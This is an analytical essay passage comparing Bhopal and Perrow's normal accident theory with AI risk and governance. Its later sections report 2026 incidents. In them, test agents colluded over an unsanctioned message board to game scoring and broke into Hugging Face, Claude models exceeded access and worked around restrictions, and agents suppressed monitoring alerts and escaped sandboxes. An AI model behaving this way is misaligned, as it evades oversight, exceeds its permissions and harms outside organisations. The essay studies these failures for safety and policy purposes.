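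The chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz warned against assuming that managers simply put costs before safety. In American Scientist (2002), he wrote that managers are only human and do not always realize what their decisions will lead to. Some evidence from Bhopal supports this. Macleod thinks the local managers underestimated the danger of the stored MIC once production had stopped, and Jones quotes a plant manager who said he hadn't known that so little gas could kill so many people. This is a good reason not to call the disaster deliberate, but it doesn't excuse the company. Organizational negligence is the failure of those who run an organization to take precautions that they knew of, or should have known of, and could have afforded, and a company that makes MIC should know how poisonous it is.

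### What working safeguards could have done

The charge of neglect usually rests on safeguards that were out of service, some of which could not have handled the leak even in perfect condition. If the scrubber could treat 5 to 8 tons of MIC, as Perrow says, it would have treated only about 12 to 20 per cent of the 41 tonnes that Gupta thinks escaped, or between 17 and 29 per cent of the more likely 28 to 30 tonnes.

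Even these percentages may be generous, because the gas came out so fast. Union Carbide's investigators calculated that the pressure in the tank averaged more than four times its design limit while the relief valve was open. Gupta says the scrubber could take 15 pounds per square inch, whereas the disc that released gas into it burst at 40. Pressure drops along a pipe, so the comparison doesn't prove that the scrubber would have failed, but nobody seems to have designed it for a runaway reaction. Gupta also considers the refrigeration unit too small to control such a reaction. The water jets could not reach the escaping gas.

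The Loss Prevention Bulletin summary blames the scale of the disaster on the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". The words "previously well designed" are hard to accept, because several of the safeguards were too weak for the job as well as badly maintained. These design flaws shift some of the responsibility from the people who maintained the plant to the people who designed it. They do not make Bhopal a system accident, because anyone could have compared the scrubber's capacity with the tank's contents.

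Maintenance still mattered, especially for the safeguards meant to act early. Macleod thinks refrigeration and reliable temperature gauges might have given the operators time to prevent the release. A lit flare might have burned much of the gas the scrubber missed, although the flare's capacity is also in doubt.

So many safeguards were out of service on the same night because their outages had shared causes. Invented numbers show how much difference this makes. If a plant has four safeguards, each out of service one day in ten independently of the others, the chance that all four are out on a given day is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is about one day in 27 years. If instead a single budget decision disables all four, and it is in force one day in ten, they are all out together a thousand times as often, even though each safeguard's own record looks the same. A fifth safeguard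 would cut the risk by another factor of ten in the independent case, but would not reduce it at all if the same decision disabled it too.

Bhopal's safeguards failed together in large part because of a plan to wind down a loss-making plant and a mistaken belief that the stored MIC was no longer dangerous. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shutting down the refrigeration also left the plant without its temperature alarm, and staff put the scrubber's pumps on standby when MIC production ended in October. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin summary, people let these defences lapse without recognizing the danger that remained.

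Other common causes were harder to see. AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, an earlier article in Bloch and Vaughen's series, explains that the failure of a single pump could defeat several layers of protection. The pump circulated MIC through the cooler and kept the tank mixed. According to Bloch's analysis for the Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), when the pump failed, the tank often grew too warm for its temperature gauge to register, and with no pressure alarm either, operators could not detect contamination. Samples from an unmixed tank could easily miss the contamination too.

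Perrow listed "common-mode connections" like this as a feature of complex systems. A common-cause failure can therefore contribute to a system accident or to one caused by negligence. It resembles a system accident when operators depend on a pump without knowing how many safeguards need it, but it is negligence when managers switch off the safeguards to save money. Bhopal had some of both, though the managers' decisions were much easier to correct.

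### Objections to the theory itself

Besides questioning the example of Three Mile Island, Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow could accept this, since he said the same. A rare kind of accident still matters if it can cause a reactor meltdown. But the effort test makes the category even smaller, and if Three Mile Island doesn't belong in it, Perrow needs to show which accidents do.

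Hopkins also objected that the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that nobody can tell what it covers. Leveson and colleagues make a similar complaint about Perrow's chart of systems. Mining sits low on the chart but has always been dangerous, while nuclear weapons sit in the most dangerous corner and none has ever detonated by accident. The comparison is not quite fair, because Perrow was predicting which systems would have *system* accidents, and he expected mines to have plenty of ordinary ones. To test that prediction, researchers need to measure complexity and coupling without looking at the accident record. Perrow's best reply was that Wolf and Berniker had done this for petrochemical plants in 1999 and that their results supported him. Studies like theirs test the theory much better than arguments about Bhopal do, because one accident can't show whether complex plants have more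 accidents than simple ones.

Two more of Hopkins's objections fit Bhopal rather well. He argued that later versions of the theory, which bring in power and group interests, replace the original instead of extending it, and that the theory has little relevance to policy. Perrow's explanation of Bhopal rests on cost-cutting, self-interested investigations and risks passed on to the public, none of which requires interactive complexity. His remedy of smaller stocks doesn't require it either, since it would be just as sensible for a simple plant with a large tank of poison. Perrow could reply that some systems, such as existing nuclear power plants, can't be shrunk. The original theory does matter for policy there, because if good management can't prevent an accident, the remaining choices are to redesign the plants or close them.

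Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), who come from engineering, agree with Perrow in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that extra safety devices can make a system more complex and even cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Their main objection is that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means spare or duplicate protection. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify the process, put slack between its parts, or limit the harm without predicting every cause, as lifeboats do on a ship.

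This misdescribes Perrow, who wanted to redesign, shrink or abolish the most dangerous systems. The objection is stronger against his claim that accidents are inevitable. If engineers can redesign a plant so that its parts interact less, accidents are inevitable only for a particular design, not for a whole technology. Perrow came close to conceding this when he wrote that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable, but he doubted that companies would accept the loss of efficiency.

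### Negligence in court

An organization can be negligent without anyone having broken the law. A criminal court has to decide whether particular defendants failed in a legal duty and so caused deaths. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former executives of Union Carbide India, one of whom had already died, of causing death by negligence. Macleod reports that the court sentenced the other seven to two years in prison, the maximum for the offence, and fined them 100,000 rupees, about $2,100. It gave them leave to appeal and released them on bail the same day.

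The convictions support Perrow's view that the fault lay above the operators. They do not show how much of it belonged to the American parent company, because all the defendants had worked for its Indian subsidiary. The civil claims do not show this either, since Union Carbide and the Indian government settled them out of court in 1989. According to Jones, Union Carbide accepted "moral responsibility" soon after the leak but denied legal liability. A successful appeal by the executives would not make Bhopal a system accident. A court might clear them all for lack of proof about who decided what, but the company would still have left a tank of MIC uncooled for months.

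## What the distinction changes for AI systems

AI developers can have either kind of accident that Perrow described, system accidents or accidents caused by neglect. The two kinds need different remedies, but writers on AI have borrowed his theory of system accidents more often than his verdict on Bhopal.

### The theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, was early to apply normal accident theory to AI, in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes his reasons for thinking that AI systems, even those built for one narrow task, are prone to normal accidents. The systems are complex and opaque and interact very fast, their designers have objectives that compete with safety, and developers are racing one another. Opacity and speed correspond closely to interactive complexity and tight coupling. The competing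 objectives and the race instead explain why a company might skip a precaution it knew about, and an accident caused that way would be more like Bhopal than Three Mile Island.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy judged the AI of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten, for example if somebody gave a language model control of a car's brakes and steering. In that case they would add a screen where the user confirms each operation, to restore some slack.

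Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's two. The first is availability. Few people can build a reactor, but anyone can download a model and run it on ordinary hardware, so a failure can start anywhere. The second is incompleteness, meaning that a model has limited accuracy and may fail on data unlike its training data. They credit part of this point to Alan Chan's *Loss of Control* (2021), another paper that applies Perrow to AI.

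The two factors that Bianchi and colleagues add, availability and incompleteness, are real sources of risk, but neither makes an accident "normal" in Perrow's sense. Availability affects how many people can have an accident. Incompleteness is a known defect, and a developer who releases a model knowing that it gets one answer in five wrong can hardly call the errors unanticipated. The paper's examples don't fit Perrow's definition either. In one, a single component failed when a translation program turned "Good morning" into "Attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. Bianchi and colleagues also write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although he counted it among the avoidable accidents.

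Other writers have stayed closer to Perrow. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) keeps his distinction between the two kinds of accident, and predicts more normal accidents as AI makes systems harder for their operators to understand. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) correctly reports that Perrow blamed Bhopal on serious managerial failures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses Bhopal to show how competition could lead AI companies to cut corners. Bhopal is good evidence about cost-cutting but weaker evidence about competition, because Union Carbide was winding down a plant that lost money.

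*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly adds that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions that matter there. A large number of parameters doesn't show that a system will have system accidents.

### Accidents that begin in development

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces military software accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop their software. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer that long. The study concludes that the accident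 was not "normal", despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because people understood the cause and had a remedy. Perrow reasoned the same way about Bhopal.

The study argues that the failure at Dhahran came from the distance between the soldiers and the contractor, Raytheon, and not simply from the people in charge that day, so a better safety culture in the Army would not have prevented it. Military software projects usually go through specification, design, construction and testing in a fixed order, and users have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. The study therefore recommends giving users early versions and revising the software as they find problems. It concedes that even these users might not anticipate every situation, so system accidents remain possible.

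Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list Bhopal among the disasters that people wrongly take for freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They also cite Perrow's point that parts can all work as intended and still cause a disaster together. A developer therefore can't show that an AI system is safe by testing the model alone. Perrow's point is compatible with a finding of negligence, because a company can be negligent by testing the parts without examining how they fit together.

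### What each diagnosis recommends

If the danger is a system accident, extra care will not remove it, so the remedy is to change the system or do without it. For AI agents, which are models that act on a computer on their own, this means keeping them separate from one another, putting delays or human approval between their decisions and the effects, and limiting what they can reach. Maas's approach, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* presents it, points to limits on AI's autonomy, speed and integration into important social functions. Bianchi and colleagues reject the most drastic remedy, writing that "abandoning AI is not an option", whereas Perrow was willing to abandon nuclear power.

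If the danger is neglect, society can keep the system and use binding standards, unannounced inspections, and liability for harm to make its owners take the precautions they already know about. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that where errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organization, the kind that runs dangerous technology with very few accidents.

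Liability gives a company no financial reason to worry about damage beyond the most it could have to pay. After Bhopal, for example, Union Carbide's first offer was no more than its insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which takes nuclear power as its closest parallel to advanced AI, points out that a cap on a nuclear operator's liability helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm.

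Each diagnosis can also mislead. A careless developer can use the word "normal" as an excuse, and Kroll and colleagues describe how responsibility disappears when an organization treats failures as inevitable and unpredictable. Blaming every accident on negligence, however, suggests that a careful developer will avoid accidents. A company that passed every inspection could then keep connecting thousands of agents to one another and see no reason to ask whether it should.

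The remedies can conflict. An inspector may demand another automatic monitor, which adds another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Limiting what an agent can reach avoids this conflict and works whether the diagnosis is a normal accident or negligence, just as storing less MIC would have at Bhopal. A regulator can therefore require such limits without first settling the argument about causes.

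### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had instructions to hack, but, as the broadcaster KQED put it, "They were not told to leave the building". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI evaluation group METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined what the agents had done in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

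OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes (closed test environments), but according to Greenblatt's summary of the report, about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and 700 agents joined it. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

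The Hugging Face attack looks a good deal like a system accident. The message board, like the jumper line at Bhopal, connected parts the designers had meant to keep separate. The system was also tightly coupled, since one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI was unaware of the attack, and according to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. One of the investigators titled their account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

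California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI and sued the company in November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accuses it of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky models. That would take away some of the gain from shifting risk onto the public. Perrow thought this gain was one reason preventable accidents keep happening.

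The best evidence for Bonta's view comes from OpenAI, which has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Its spokesman also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it makes it harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

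Some of the suit's other evidence is weaker. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Unless OpenAI knew this by July, the disclosure doesn't show what the company should have foreseen then. The METR and Redwood report cannot settle the matter, because its agreed scope did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

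On the evidence so far, the attack resembles Bhopal in that its general kind was foreseeable but its details were not. Checking whether supposedly isolated agents shared any service did not require predicting a message board. Whether OpenAI was negligent would depend on whether it made such a check and how seriously it took the signs in May.

### Removing live internet access

Several 2026 incidents at Anthropic, another AI developer, began more simply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. In the instructions, the partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because somebody had misconfigured the environment. The incidents therefore began with an ordinary component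 failure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls these incidents partly "a failure of operational security" and admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It also describes an older problem. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments for training its models faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as the night shift at Bhopal distrusted the pressure gauge. Perrow would have recognized the production pressure, but he would also have wanted someone other than Anthropic to investigate it.

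In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around data access restrictions. The company described the real-world impact as minimal. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

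Cutting off access removes the hazard instead of adding another guard. It is the closest AI equivalent to DuPont replacing a large MIC tank with a closed loop. Without a connection, neither a careless instruction nor an unforeseen interaction can cause an agent to send a form to a real website.

The measure has limits. It covers evaluations, but many agents that people use for ordinary work need the web to be useful. It also depends on the connection actually being off, and the four earlier cases happened in tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic can restore access at any time, just as MIC storage returned to the plant at Institute.

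Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given up the technology. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that both companies have slowed or paused some work, "but neither is stopping".

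### Where the analogy strains

An AI agent that works around a restriction is doing something closer to searching for a way past it, whereas the water at Bhopal got through a leaking valve without any search. The agent's behavior is therefore neither a broken part nor a chance interaction, and it has no obvious place in Perrow's categories.

This changes how to calculate the risk that safeguards fail. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a gap in its sandbox during a test, and 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If an agent that finds the gap can tell the others, all of them will soon know about it. Extra layers of protection still help, but engineers can't simply multiply the layers' failure rates as they might for pumps and valves, because the agents keep trying and go wherever the protection is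 weakest.

The behaviour may still have an ordinary cause earlier, in training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments, many of which had let earlier models earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. If flawed training produces agents that work around restrictions, developers can look for the flaws in advance, and an agent's persistence is partly a defect in how it was made. This would fit *Machine Failing*'s argument that the decisive mistakes come early. However, Anthropic warns that cheating in training is not the only cause.

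The experiment is also evidence against treating AI as just another engineered system, as Kroll and colleagues nearly do. They are right that a well-behaved model does not make the whole system safe. But a gap in a sandbox is much more dangerous when the model looks for gaps than when it stops and reports them, so the model's tendencies deserve attention too.

AI models also differ from chemicals in how they can be copied. Dividing a chemical among several stores limits what an accident at any one of them can release, but copying an AI model onto several computers puts the whole model on each. The copies also share the same flaws, so a single flaw can make them all fail, which is called common-cause failure. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't delete their copies. For AI, the equivalent of a smaller stock is therefore a limit on what each copy can reach and do, which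 is easier to enforce while the developer still controls the computers.

### Clean records and forecasts

No AI accident has yet killed people on the scale of Bhopal. This is weak evidence of safety because of Perrow's Union Carbide factor: a serious accident becomes a catastrophe only under a rare combination of circumstances. If one serious incident in 32 became a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 20 incidents without one would be (31/32)²⁰, or about 53 per cent. If one in two did, getting through all 20 would be nearly impossible. A clean record can therefore rule out very high risks but not moderate ones, and it is an even less reliable guide when the agents become more capable each year.

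Part of the good fortune in the Hugging Face incident was that the agents attacked a technology company that could detect the intrusion and shut it down. Many other organizations might have taken much longer to notice.

Counting incidents is more informative than waiting for catastrophes. After its first search missed a case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. This is useful evidence, although Anthropic was checking itself with its own model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and ideally let independent researchers investigate the worst.

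A clean record doesn't prove the pessimists right either. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that a normal accident in AI was "only a matter of time", but a forecast with no date or rate is almost impossible to refute. Perrow's discussion of the Y2K problem is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would fail at the start of 2000. In a postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow considered whether small date errors might interact across connected systems and cause much wider failures.

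There were only scattered faults in the new year. Companies and governments had spent heavily on repairs, which probably prevented many failures, but countries that had prepared much less also had little trouble. Connected systems evidently had more slack than the worst forecasts assumed. Perrow's theory had given good reasons to look for dangerous connections, but no one could use it to estimate how likely a disaster was.
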